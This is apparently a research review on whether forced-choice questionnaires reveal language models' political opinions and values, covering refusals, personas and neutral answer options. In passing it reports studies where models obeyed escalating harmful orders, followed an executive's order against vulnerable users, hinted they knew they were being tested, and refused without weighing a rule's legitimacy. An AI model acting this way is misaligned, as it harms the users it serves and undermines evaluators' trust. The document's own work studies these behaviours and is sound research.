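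The models' willingness to help did depend to some extent on whether the rule was defensible. They helped with 24.6% of requests about indefensible rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones, and the gap widened to 33 percentage points where no dangerous knowledge was involved. A model counted as "considering" a rule if it merely treated the rule's legitimacy as an open question, so it could do that and still decide that the user's plan was too risky. GPT-5.4 flagged some separate harm in about 70% of the unhelpful replies, although Pattison and colleagues think that figure is too high.

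Human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too often labelled a model as having considered the rule, so 57.5% is probably an overestimate. They agreed with 96% of its labels saying a model hadn't considered the rule, which makes those failures the more secure finding. They account for roughly two-fifths of all refusals. Refusing less often wasn't a sign of better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests about indefensible rules, the highest share of any model, but also with a third of requests about fair ones.

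Helping someone break a rule is different from giving an opinion on tax, and the neutrality rules don't cover it. The study shows that models can refuse without much judgement, so it is plausible that some political refusals work the same way. In a small example from politics, Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate Kamala Harris's popularity but would estimate Donald Trump's, a difference that no sensible principle of neutrality would produce.

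Defenders can reply that even if declining is a reflex, it is still what users see. Someone who asks about taxing the rich gets a two-sided answer, and a test that replaces it with "disagree" misrepresents what that person will read. This is a good reason to report how often models decline, but it doesn't support the claim that declining is part of what the model values, because a model can have a reflex that doesn't express any priority. The cause also matters for predicting what a model will do in new situations, since a reflex may disappear when the wording changes.

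### Four reasons for declining

A model might decline to respond to the tax proposition out of principle, uncertainty, lack of a preference, or habit. These reasons can overlap, and a model's reasons may vary by topic. An evaluator can test for each by changing one feature of the question and seeing whether the model then answers.

| Reason for declining | Change that should produce an answer | Likely forced answers |
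|---|---|---|
| Principle: it isn't the model's place to take sides | Choose a similar topic with no real dispute | Steady if the model has an opinion, mixed if not |
| Uncertainty: the model lacks information | Supply the missing facts | Mixed, then steadier as facts arrive |
| No preference: the options seem equally good | Make one option clearly better | Mixed, or dependent on details such as the order of options |
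| Habit: familiar wording triggers a stock reply | Keep the meaning but change the wording | Could be steady or mixed |

Uncertainty is the easiest of these to test. "The rich are too highly taxed" doesn't specify a country, a tax rate or what the money pays for. If the model takes a side once it has those details, it probably declined because it lacked information. A model with no preference would still be undecided with the details, but improving one of the options should lead it to choose that one, just as a larger sum settled GPT-4o's choice between money and a car.

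It is harder to tell principle from habit, because in both cases the model declines on contested topics and answers on others. Forced answers don't distinguish the two, as the table shows, and neither does resistance to pressure. Both GPT-4 versions that Röttger and colleagues tested almost never gave in, even when the prompt included threats to the user's job and the life of the user's grandmother, but a strong habit could explain that just as well as a firm principle could.

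OpenAI's question about tall people is more useful, because it sounds like a dispute over who may compete in sport but has an obvious answer. A model acting on principle should answer yes, while one reacting to the wording might call it a complex question with many perspectives, which OpenAI gives as an example of a bad reply. The evaluator can also reverse the proposition, since a model that is neutral on principle should decline "the rich are too lightly taxed" as often as it declines the original.

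The model's own explanation for declining is weak evidence, because a reply that says the model can't express opinions may still argue for one side. Inability is also an unlikely explanation for newer assistants. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) audited six, and all of them would side with the user about pineapple on pizza.

Anthropic's training method shows why it is hard to tell from outside whether a model declines on principle or out of habit. The company rewards replies that come closer to a trait it has described in writing. A model could earn those rewards by learning that it shouldn't influence people's politics, or by learning to hold back whenever abortion, gun control or another familiar controversy comes up. Its replies on those topics would look the same either way, but they should differ on a controversy that began after training ended, because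 a model with only the habit would have no stock reply to give.

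## The view that pressured behaviour is real but separate

A model's tendency to decline to respond to the tax proposition and its tendency to answer "disagree" when forced may both be real, and neither has to be hiding the other. On this view, evaluators can collect forced answers, but they make a mistake when they report that the model disagrees without adding "if told to pick one of four options".

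People's behaviour also depends on their surroundings. Someone can be patient with customers and short-tempered at home, and a description of their temperament based on only one of these would mislead. Suppose P(a | q, c) is the probability that a model gives answer a to question q under conditions c, which include the instructions, the answer format, any persona and whatever the user has already said. A forced test estimates this probability for one set of conditions. A local claim covers only those conditions, whereas a claim about the model's whole character also covers others.

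A general claim, such as "this model is left-wing", covers many sets of conditions. An evaluator can support it by showing that the answers barely change from one set to another. If they do change, the evaluator can still estimate how often users will see each answer:

P(a | q) = Σ_c w(c) P(a | q, c),

where w(c) is the share of real conversations about q that take place under conditions c. If one such conversation in a thousand forbids declining, the forced answer supplies a thousandth of the total, however steady it is.

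Timoneda similarly describes political behaviour as a policy that depends on the topic and on what the model knows about the user, rather than as a fixed position. Röttger and colleagues recommend that evaluators make "local rather than global claims" about values and choose settings that match what users do, for example by examining the politics of essays a model writes instead of asking about its values. They apply this advice to open-ended tests as well as forced ones, because small changes in wording altered their models' answers in both.

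### Models as role-players

Much of the theory behind this view comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). It starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further as an assistant. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer can begin the text with a hidden passage that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as that character plausibly would. The user's messages become part of the same text, so users can change the character, intentionally or not.

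The comparison with an actor is inexact, because an actor knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model instead maintains a "superposition" of characters that all fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person will normally pick an object and stick to it, but a chatbot may simply give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player then gives up and asks what the object was, regenerating the reply can produce a different object.

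An opinion on taxing the rich could be like that object. The model may not have settled on an opinion before the prompt required one, in which case several would fit the conversation equally well. This challenges the idea that getting past a model's refusals reveals its "true thoughts", as Huang and colleagues said of GPT-4. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a safety bypass shows the model can play disagreeable characters. But they think it is a mistake to infer an agenda behind the characters, and say there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

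They also suggest a way to tell different kinds of false statement apart, and it works for opinions too. When a chatbot is making things up, its replies vary widely if the user regenerates them. When it is playing a character who sincerely believes something false, they hardly vary. A deceptive character may also give steady replies in one conversation, but asking the same question in other contexts can expose the deception. A steady "disagree" on the tax proposition would therefore be inconclusive, because the prompt might have limited the model to characters who disagree. The evaluator would also need to ask the question in other contexts.

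All of this is about base models, but the assistants that evaluators test have had much further training. Shanahan and colleagues say that the effect of this training on their account is unclear, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. Röttger and colleagues argue that it gives a model default positions, so it makes sense to ask about them. They place the models they tested somewhere between a stable persona and an endless range of characters. The models gave the same opinion on some propositions however the researchers asked, but on others their answers varied between prompts, as if drawn from a range of opinions.

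*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture across nine models and 24 political issues. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, the model's stance stayed the same under every prompting method the researchers tried, including rewording the question and asking it in another language. In the other 98, it changed at least once. A general claim about a model's stance on an issue has decent support in the first group but very little in the second.

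A defender of the role-play account could say that later training makes one character, the assistant, far more probable than the others. That is plausible, but it weakens the account considerably. If the assistant appears in nearly every conversation and has steady opinions, most people would call those the model's opinions. The account would still give us reason to doubt that answers to an unusual prompt reveal the model's opinions, but it would no longer imply that the model has none.

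### What a persona does to the answers

Researchers can test how far a model's answers depend on the character it plays by changing the character and keeping the questions the same. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven openly available models and had each model take it as 200,000 different people. The character descriptions were short and mostly unrelated to politics (for example, "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics"). The researchers then repeated the test twice, adding "right-authoritarian" to every description in one round and "left-libertarian" in the other. The three rounds produced more than 260 million answers.

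Without the labels, most results stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass but were still widely scattered. They covered 14% to 35% of the compass for the four smaller models and 37% to 49% for the three larger ones. Compared with a model's average, people in business tended to come out further to the right on economics, and people interested in history further to the left. The descriptions may have contained some political hints, so the occupations alone might not explain this.

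The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, moved an average of 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 towards authoritarianism, on axes 20 points long. The left-libertarian label made every model more libertarian, but three of the four smaller ones unexpectedly also moved to the economic right, in one case by 2.8 points. Perhaps these models associate "libertarian" with free markets, as many Americans do.

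Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology depends on context and is not a fixed attribute. Their method suits that conclusion, since they were studying how answers change. But the model had to choose one of the test's four options for every character it played, such as a Sri Lankan coach, so the study can't show how often it would have declined to answer if it could.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, with fewer but much more forceful personas. The 12 personas were 70 to 250 words long and used phrases such as "You believe...". They were placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The personas leaned towards the economic left, the economic right, liberty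 or authority, each at three levels of intensity. Each model answered 70 political questions ten times with each persona and ten times without one, choosing from five labels, one of which was neutral, for a total of 63,700 answers.

The persona largely determined the result. On a scale from 0 for authority to 100 for liberty, the models averaged about 56 without a persona and about 6 when playing a hardline authoritarian, and all seven crossed the midpoint. Across the whole experiment, the persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in scores for social progress and tradition. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either.

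Those percentages depend on which personas the researchers chose, as they acknowledge. If the personas had moved the economic scores half as far and nothing else had changed, the personas' share of the variation would have been about 65% instead of 88%, and the models' share about 7% instead of 2.5%. Bućan and colleagues also cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The two findings are compatible because each measures how much the choice of model matters relative to whatever else the researchers varied.

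Another result is better evidence for the role-play account. Bućan and colleagues compared how each pair of models changed their answers to the same questions when they took on the most authoritarian persona. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both models ranked the questions in the same order by how their answers shifted. If the answers had depended mainly on each model's own opinions, models from seven companies would probably have changed in more varied ways. The models seem to have reproduced a widely shared idea of what an authoritarian thinks.

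The models were far less alike without a persona. Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral label for 81.6% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for only 6.4%. The compass scores largely hide this difference, because a model that is always neutral and one whose left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out both score in the middle. Models differ a lot in how readily they take a side, but a forced test can't measure this, so the 3% figure doesn't show that they hardly differ.

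### Whether a ban on refusing works like a persona

A persona can make a model take sides even without a ban on neutral answers. In Bućan and colleagues' study, the models gave neutral answers to 37.9% of questions without a persona, but to only 1.9% when playing a radical of the economic left and to fewer than 1% when playing an extreme authoritarian or libertarian. The answer format was the same each time, so the persona must have caused the difference. A neutral answer isn't quite the same as declining, but it was the closest option available.

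The researchers also gave one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, explicit permission to refuse while it played extreme characters, and it refused only 5 times in 420. They take this as a sign that their format wasn't suppressing many refusals, which is fair for those characters on that model. But the personas had already supplied the opinions, so the model had little reason to refuse. The check doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done with the same permission and no persona.

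A ban and a persona can therefore both make neutral answers disappear, but they might work differently, because a persona prescribes views and a ban only requires a choice. Bućan and colleagues have some evidence that the content matters. They gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona called "The Reflective Inquirer", which was as long as the extreme personas but had no political views. It moved the model's position by 3.9 points on the 100-point scales, compared with an average of 37.8 for four extreme personas. An instruction to pick an option has no political content either, so it might also move a model's position only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because a model given the inquirer persona can still answer neutrally.

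Debevc and colleagues tried a different sentence, which assigned the model no character but reminded it that it was taking a political test. In most runs, the answers moved slightly closer to the centre of the political compass. This suggests that an instruction can shift a model's answers a little without making it take on a recognizable character.

A model playing a persona also expresses opinions that the persona's description leaves out. In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues gave the models personas with views on economics and government power but none on tradition or social progress. Each model's score on tradition and progress still varied by 32 to 62 points across personas. All seven models scored on the traditional side when playing a right-wing authoritarian and on the progressive side when playing the other three personas. Overlap between the questions may explain part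 of this, but it is also what one would expect if the models were filling in the rest of a character.

Evaluators could test what a ban on declining does by asking the same questions twice, first with declining allowed and then with it forbidden. If the model keeps the positions it took the first time and gives new answers only where it had declined, the ban has just removed an option. If its earlier positions also shift, and they shift together in a pattern that matches one type of person's opinions, the ban is having the same effect as assigning the model a persona.

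The evaluator could also follow the forced answer with a request for help with an essay about taxing the rich, without demanding another choice. A model playing a character would probably stay in character for the essay, whereas a model that was only obeying a rule about the previous question could go back to presenting both sides. Neither persona study made these comparisons. The result may well depend on the wording, because "Only answer with the label" suggests no particular character, while a plea from a user who is about to be fired casts the model as a rescuer.

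### Applying pressure on purpose

If pressured behaviour is real, it is worth studying because users insist on straight answers, employers give orders in the system prompt, and some commercial uses don't allow the model to decline. A test that used only polite requests would miss what a model does in these situations. On this view, evaluators need only use the kind of pressure they want to study and describe it when they report the results.

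A finding about pressured behaviour can apply to more than one exact prompt. If it didn't, it would predict nothing, because nobody will send that prompt again. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of request that lead a model to break its developer's description of how it should behave. Each category has to be broad enough to turn up in real use, unlike the odd strings of text that some automated attacks produce. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* aims for realism in another way, by applying pressure over several turns of conversation. It divides Anthropic's published rules into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197.

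Researchers have also adapted Stanley Milgram's psychology experiment on obedience, published in 1963, for language models. In the original, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% continued to the highest level. A recent study put 11 openly available language models in the volunteer's place, with scripted programs as the experimenter and the stranger. At each of 12 shock levels, the model had to begin its reply with a word indicating whether it had pressed the button or refused. The experimenter responded to refusals with up to five increasingly insistent orders, and the trial ended if the model still refused after the last. Across 2,640 trials in eight versions of the experiment, most models reached the highest shock or came close to it, even though they expressed distress.

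Unlike a forced questionnaire, this experiment always offered refusal as a valid answer, but replies had to begin with a required word. Some models refused in ordinary prose without that word. The program discarded those replies and asked again, and the models sometimes complied on the second attempt.

The researchers infer that safety tests based on a single request may miss models that resist at first and then give in step by step. They suspect that a model tends to continue the pattern of its own earlier actions. Their warning is reasonable for long tasks in which the orders gradually get worse. Concluding that these models are generally willing to hurt people would be a much bigger step. Milgram's experiment is famous, and a model trained on many accounts of it may be playing the obedient volunteer. Such role-play could still do harm, because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, actions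 a chatbot takes in a role have real consequences if it can send emails or use a bank account.

A shorter project tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as employees of invented companies. In each of 102 scenarios, a vulnerable person asked for help, and the model had to recommend either an option that was good for that person or a harmful one that benefited the company. GPT-4o chose the good option 53.9% of the time. When the system prompt included a notice from the chief executive to recommend the harmful option, GPT-4o never chose the good one, and adding a threat to shut the model down made almost no difference. Claude's rate fell from 85.3% to 62.7% with the notice, but rose to 75.5% when the threat was added. Some of that rise could be due to chance, because each model answered each scenario only once per condition. When Claude could reason first, it chose the good option about nine times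 in ten in all three conditions.

This design compares the same scenarios with and without the order, which gives it a great advantage over a test made up only of forced answers. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o would follow a chief executive's order against a user's interests in scenarios like these. The researchers conclude that current models could put company orders ahead of users' welfare, but they are rightly careful about generalizing. Even the 53.9% is a poor estimate of GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, because the prompt had already given the model a commercial goal and told it to recommend one of the two options. Claude also sometimes remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so real customers could get worse results from it than the test shows.

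Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, put pressure on models through the users' requests and let them reply however they liked, including by declining. They began with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. They then added versions in which the user had already made up their mind. In one request, an undecided voter demands to be told exactly which presidential candidate to vote for and to be given one-sided reasons. GPT-4.1 chose Joe Biden and Grok 4 chose Kamala Harris.

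Twelve models answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus rated each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Zhang and colleagues use these cases mainly to find faults in developers' written rules. All five OpenAI models failed a check against OpenAI's Model Spec on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which those five models disagreed strongly. The researchers then found places where the rules conflict, such as instructions to assume good intentions and to withhold information that could do harm.

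Hard requests are the right place to look for such conflicts, and the argument doesn't depend on how often users send them. But five models from one company could share a fault unrelated to the rules, and the three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also characterise the models, reporting that Claude models favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These profiles come from requests that the researchers selected because the models disagreed, and from values that Claude 4 Opus picked out because they distinguished one model's reply from the others. Both steps exaggerate the differences, so two models could look like opposites here even if they gave nearly identical replies to most of what people ask. The profiles are informative about what each company's models do when a request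 puts values in conflict, but researchers would need to sample everyday conversations to learn which values the models express in them.

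## Whether answers change when models are allowed to decline

Several studies have asked models the same questions both when they were forbidden to decline and when they were allowed to. If a model values declining, it should decline many of the questions it had been forced to answer once it is allowed to. Some of the studies count how often a model takes a side, while others look at which side it takes. Only the second kind can show whether forbidding refusal changes the positions a model would have taken anyway.

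### Five levels of force

In the best-known comparison, from January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten models, listing the four options but not telling the models to pick one. They then repeated the test with four increasingly forceful instructions, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

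With no instruction, none of the models completed the test. Two versions of a Mistral model came closest, with valid answers to 47 and 44 of the 62 propositions. The middle-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 gave 28 valid answers, and the smallest gave 4. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and Zephyr gave none, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. Outright refusals were rare, though, and most of the invalid replies that the researchers read disclaimed opinions or argued both sides.

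The effect of the instructions varied widely between models. Both versions of GPT-3.5 went from almost no valid answers to at least 50 out of 62, and the older Mistral model answered every proposition under all four instructions. GPT-4's number of valid answers hardly changed. Llama 2 complied when instructed to pick an option, but much less once the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dead grandmother, perhaps because the threats made the request look like an attempt at manipulation. Zephyr and the newer Mistral model gave the most valid answers under the mildest instruction.

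GPT-3.5's forced position on the compass therefore consisted almost entirely of opinions it gave only when forced, which is a strong reason not to present that position as its default behaviour. But a count of valid answers can't show whether forcing a model changes which side it takes. The older Mistral model gave 47 answers without being forced, and Röttger and colleagues don't report whether it gave the same 47 when forced. They write that models give different answers if nobody forces them, but the difference they measured is between answering and declining.

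### The essays were forced too

Another of their experiments did find models reversing their answers, though the result is easy to misread. The researchers asked the older Mistral model and the newer GPT-3.5 to respond to each proposition in free text, for instance in a blog post or as a guest on a podcast. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model usually agreed when it had to pick an option but usually disagreed in free text.

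The model wasn't free to decline in either version. The multiple-choice prompts used the threat about the user's job, and the free-text prompts demanded a "clear stance". The free-text prompts also changed the format and the scene, since the model was now speaking at a debate or writing for a newspaper. The reversals are therefore evidence about the effects of those changes, not about the effect of permission to decline.

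The reversals still make it hard to treat a forced "agree" as the model's real opinion, because an equally forced essay gives the opposite one. The models' multiple-choice answers were unstable. When the researchers reworded the opening question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". But instability should produce reversals in both directions, and every reversal between the multiple-choice answers and the essays went from agreement to disagreement, so noise alone doesn't explain them. Either the list of options made the models more agreeable or the essays made them more contrary.

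The researchers report that free-text answers moved mostly to the right on economics and towards liberty on social questions. A general tendency to disagree could also explain this shift. A model that disagrees more often will move right on "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" and left on "The freer the market, the freer the people", so its overall direction depends on how many of the affected propositions lean each way.

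### Sixteen values, with and without a way out

Researchers distinguish stated preferences, the values a person or model endorses in the abstract, from revealed preferences, which they infer from choices in concrete situations. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, built a test called LitmusValues to compare the two. It covers 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, which they drew from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

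For stated preferences, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between two named values, with prompts such as "Which is more important to uphold" followed by the pair. They asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, which made 1,200 questions. For revealed preferences, they used AIRiskDilemmas, 3,000 short scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, the system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scenarios and listed the values that supported each action. Choosing an action counts as a win for the values that support it and a loss for the values that support the other action, and a chess rating system converts the wins and losses into a ranking.

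Both halves of the test forced an answer. The abstract questions told the model to output only one of the two values, and the dilemmas told it to reply with either "Action 1" or "Action 2". The two rankings hardly matched. Both models ranked privacy 14th in the abstract and first in the dilemmas. The researchers measured the overall match with Spearman's rank correlation, which for 16 values is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 680,

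where d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. GPT-4o scored −0.115 and Claude −0.318. Chance alone would put two random rankings at least as far from zero as Claude's almost a quarter of the time, so "unrelated" describes this result better than "opposed".

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, suspected that forcing models to choose had caused some of the mismatch, and ran the comparison on 24 models with two extra options. In the abstract questions, one option was that the two values should carry equal weight, and the other was that it depended or the model couldn't decide. The dilemmas offered similar options, labelled "Equal" and "Depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings and excluded any model that gave them more than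 99% of the time.

Every model often chose the new neutral options in the abstract questions, at rates from 48.2% to 100%. The models varied more in the dilemmas. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked an action, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model were neutral in nearly every case.

When the researchers forced models to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, as in the original test, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. When they allowed neutral answers only in the abstract questions, the correlation rose markedly across the models. For the largest Llama 3.1, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so a value's positions in the two rankings typically differed by under four places instead of nearly six. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for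 many models.

The middle result is good evidence that forced choices aren't meaningless. If models picked actions at random when a dilemma forbade neutrality, no ranking of their stated values would predict those picks. But the result supports only part of the hidden-values view, because the ranking that predicted the forced choices came from values the models had volunteered. Forcing models to answer the abstract questions had made that ranking worse by mixing weak or arbitrary answers with firm ones.

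Some of the rise could be due to a change in wording, if the forced baseline kept the original abstract questions. The new ones ask which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to a dilemma than asking which is "more important to uphold". A link with capability also appeared in the middle condition, where the more capable of the 16 models with a published capability score had better-matched rankings (ρ = 0.58). An alternative measure of this link was weaker and could easily have been due to chance.

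The collapse in the final condition supports the other side, since it shows that many models won't commit to an action if they have an alternative, but it doesn't show that they lack values. If a model takes a side in only a few dozen of the 3,000 dilemmas, there is very little data for ranking 16 values, and noise alone would pull the correlation towards zero. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this condition. Chiu and colleagues had also told Claude to make each dilemma hard to decide, with "no definite answer", so a model that answers "Depends" may be right.

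Mahajan and colleagues don't compare volunteered and forced actions on each dilemma either. The two rankings are based on different dilemmas, so they can differ even if no individual choice changes.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of stated values and instructed it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. If the ranking were already guiding the model's choices, this instruction should have changed little or made the choices match the ranking better. For many models the match got worse, consistently so for the Claude models. Perhaps a strict order of 16 priorities is a poor way to resolve a dilemma, but the result doesn't suggest that models normally use one.

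### When the options are tied

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell checked whether the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o could come from forcing the model to break ties. For every pair of the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save one person from the first country or one from the second.

On a four-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. The researchers then added a fifth point in the middle, labelled "No preference". GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons, and all 11 countries got the same score.

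So the ranking came from comparisons in which GPT-4o called the options equal when allowed to. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the exchange rates, because a model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones shouldn't treat a choice between one of each as a tie. A defender of those rates could reply that a model trained to make a good impression would choose "No preference", and Mazeika and colleagues did expect direct questions to produce denials.

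The experiment can't settle that, because it only compared one life with one life. Offering "No preference" in a choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person would be a better test. A model that counts lives equally should save the ten, while one that held the published exchange rate would be close to indifferent. A model that answers "No preference" regardless of the numbers is probably giving a stock reply. It would also help to test more than one model and to use the original scoring method, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting curves.

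The missing midpoint seems to matter less when the options aren't tied. In the same study, five models rated job applicants' cover letters on four-, five- and six-point scales. Only the five-point scale had a neutral midpoint. Changing the scale shifted average ratings by 0.03 to 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1. Most of these shifts were too large to be chance, but they were minor compared with the disappearance of an entire ranking.

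*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to make predictable assumptions instead of abstaining when the information given doesn't determine which option somebody prefers. For example, they may complete a partial list in alphabetical order. This is evidence that models have the kind of tie-breaking habits that could mimic a ranking of countries. An explicit "uncertain" option stopped this behaviour in some settings but not in others, so the researchers think that models sometimes fail to detect that a question has no determinate answer.

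People's answers shift systematically when a questionnaire removes the neutral option. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of consumers' judgements with and without a neutral answer. Removing it affected opinions of products with both very good and very bad features more than opinions of products that were average throughout. It also made people favour whichever option was better on the most important feature, and made them more averse to risk. Without a neutral answer, someone torn over a laptop with an excellent battery and a terrible screen will tend to judge it by whichever of the two matters more to them.

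A forced answer can therefore reveal something real about a person's priorities and still misrepresent their overall attitude, which was ambivalent. This fits the view that pressured behaviour is real but separate better than it fits either rival view. It is unknown whether models resolve ambivalence in the same way, and their training might give them quite different fallbacks.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found across seven studies that shoppers were more likely to put off a decision when no option had a decisive advantage. If models behaved the same way, they would decline mostly on questions where their forced answers are close to an even split.

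### Prejudice tests on newer models

The closest thing to a replication on recent models comes from research on social bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3.6, on questions with two possible answers and too little information to decide between them. A typical question says that a school is hiring a maths teacher and asks whether it should choose Mary or James. The researchers asked each question 25 times in each order of the options, first with only the two answers and then with a third option, "Prefer not to answer".

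A model's lean here is the difference between how often it chooses each of the two kinds of answer, so a model that picks one kind 80% of the time and the other 20% has a lean of 60 points. The table gives the results for gender on five existing sets of questions, with the models reasoning step by step before answering.

| Question | Share of "Prefer not to answer", lowest to highest model | Models whose lean fell by 5 points or more | Models whose lean rose by 5 points or more |
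|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences is odder? (StereoSet) | 0.4% to 19.6% | 0 | 1 |
| Which of two sentences from Reddit is odder? (RedditBias) | 0.5% to 43.6% | 0 | 4 |
| Who played the role in an ambiguous story? (BBQ) | 80.5% to 99.7% | 9 | 0 |
| Who should get a benefit? (DiscrimEvalGen) | 38.4% to 98.0% | 4 | 2 |
| Who wrote this toxic sentence? (DecodingTrust) | 0% to 84.0% | 0 | 3 |

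Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that offering a neutral option rarely shifts a model's lean by more than 5 points, and that the model's non-neutral answers closely mirror its forced ones. This holds well for the first question and for most models on the last, but 23 of the 50 comparisons in the table shifted by at least 5 points, so "rarely" is too strong. The neutral option had the largest effect on the ambiguous stories, where it made nine of the ten models appear less biased.

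That improvement may be an artifact of the scoring. If all 25 replies to a prompt are neutral, the researchers record an even split, which adds nothing to the lean. DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B chose the neutral option in 99.5% of its replies about the stories, so only one reply in 200 named somebody. With 25 replies to a prompt, at most about one prompt in eight can have contained such a reply. The model's lean across all prompts was 8.2 points, so its lean on the prompts where it did name somebody must have been at least 60 points or so, compared with 24 points when it was forced to choose.

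When this model could decline, the few answers it still gave were much more one-sided than its forced ones. The same happened with the abstract values, where allowing neutral answers removed weak answers and left stronger ones. This supports the researchers' warning that a high rate of neutral answers is not evidence of fairness. A hiring tool that almost always declines to choose by gender, but picks the stereotyped answer when it does choose, is still biased. It would still do less harm in practice than a tool that always chooses.

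Unlike Dhar's shoppers, the models didn't decline more often when they lacked a clear favourite. When forced to say who had written a toxic sentence, the ten models leaned by 89 points on average, overwhelmingly towards men, yet they declined 29% of the time when they could. On StereoSet's odd sentences, their average lean was weaker, at 59 points, but they declined only 6% of the time. How sensitive a question sounds thus seems to affect whether a model declines, separately from how evenly the model is divided. Training to avoid certain topics and a principle against judging people by gender would explain this equally well.

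The study also bears on whether a forced model can stay neutral by choosing at random, as OpenAI recommends when a user insists on an answer. The models sometimes said they were picking at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues checked whether such a model picked the same sentence or person after they swapped the options, which would happen half the time if the choice were random. For StereoSet, the ten models picked the same sentence or person 59% to 82% of the time.

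The researchers found these claims by keyword search, which can make errors, so they also instructed the models to answer at random. Llama 3.1 still leaned by 59 points on StereoSet, but OpenAI's open model came within 3 points of an even split, and two recent Qwen models within about 5. All three were further off when asked who had written the toxic sentences, with leans of 15 to 26 points. A forced answer can therefore show a preference even when the model describes it as random, but some models can now come much closer to answering at random.

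### Whether the extra option changes the question

Adding a way to decline can also influence answers, because someone who sees "It depends" on a list may take it as a hint that a careful respondent would choose it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) raises this problem for logic puzzles, where the researchers added "unknown" to the usual "true" and "false". If the same happens with questions about values, the very high neutrality that Mahajan and colleagues found would partly reflect their list of options. Evaluators can avoid this problem by offering no list. Röttger and colleagues, for example, could have left the demand for a clear stance out of their essay prompts.

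Models don't always decline when they are allowed to, however. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models would allocate scarce organs between patients, included the option of flipping a coin. It reports that models almost never expressed indecision, whereas people often declined to make a definite choice. Choosing between patients is morally hard, so this result makes it less likely that models' neutrality elsewhere comes from a general sense of moral difficulty, and more likely that it depends on the subject or the wording.

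Sometimes a model rejects both options because it prefers something else. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two alternatives to each dilemma, a compromise and an action that reframed the problem. People and most of the models chose the compromise more than any other option. When a model prefers an option that isn't offered, a forced choice is at best evidence of its second preference, and allowing it to answer "Equal" or "Depends" wouldn't capture its first.

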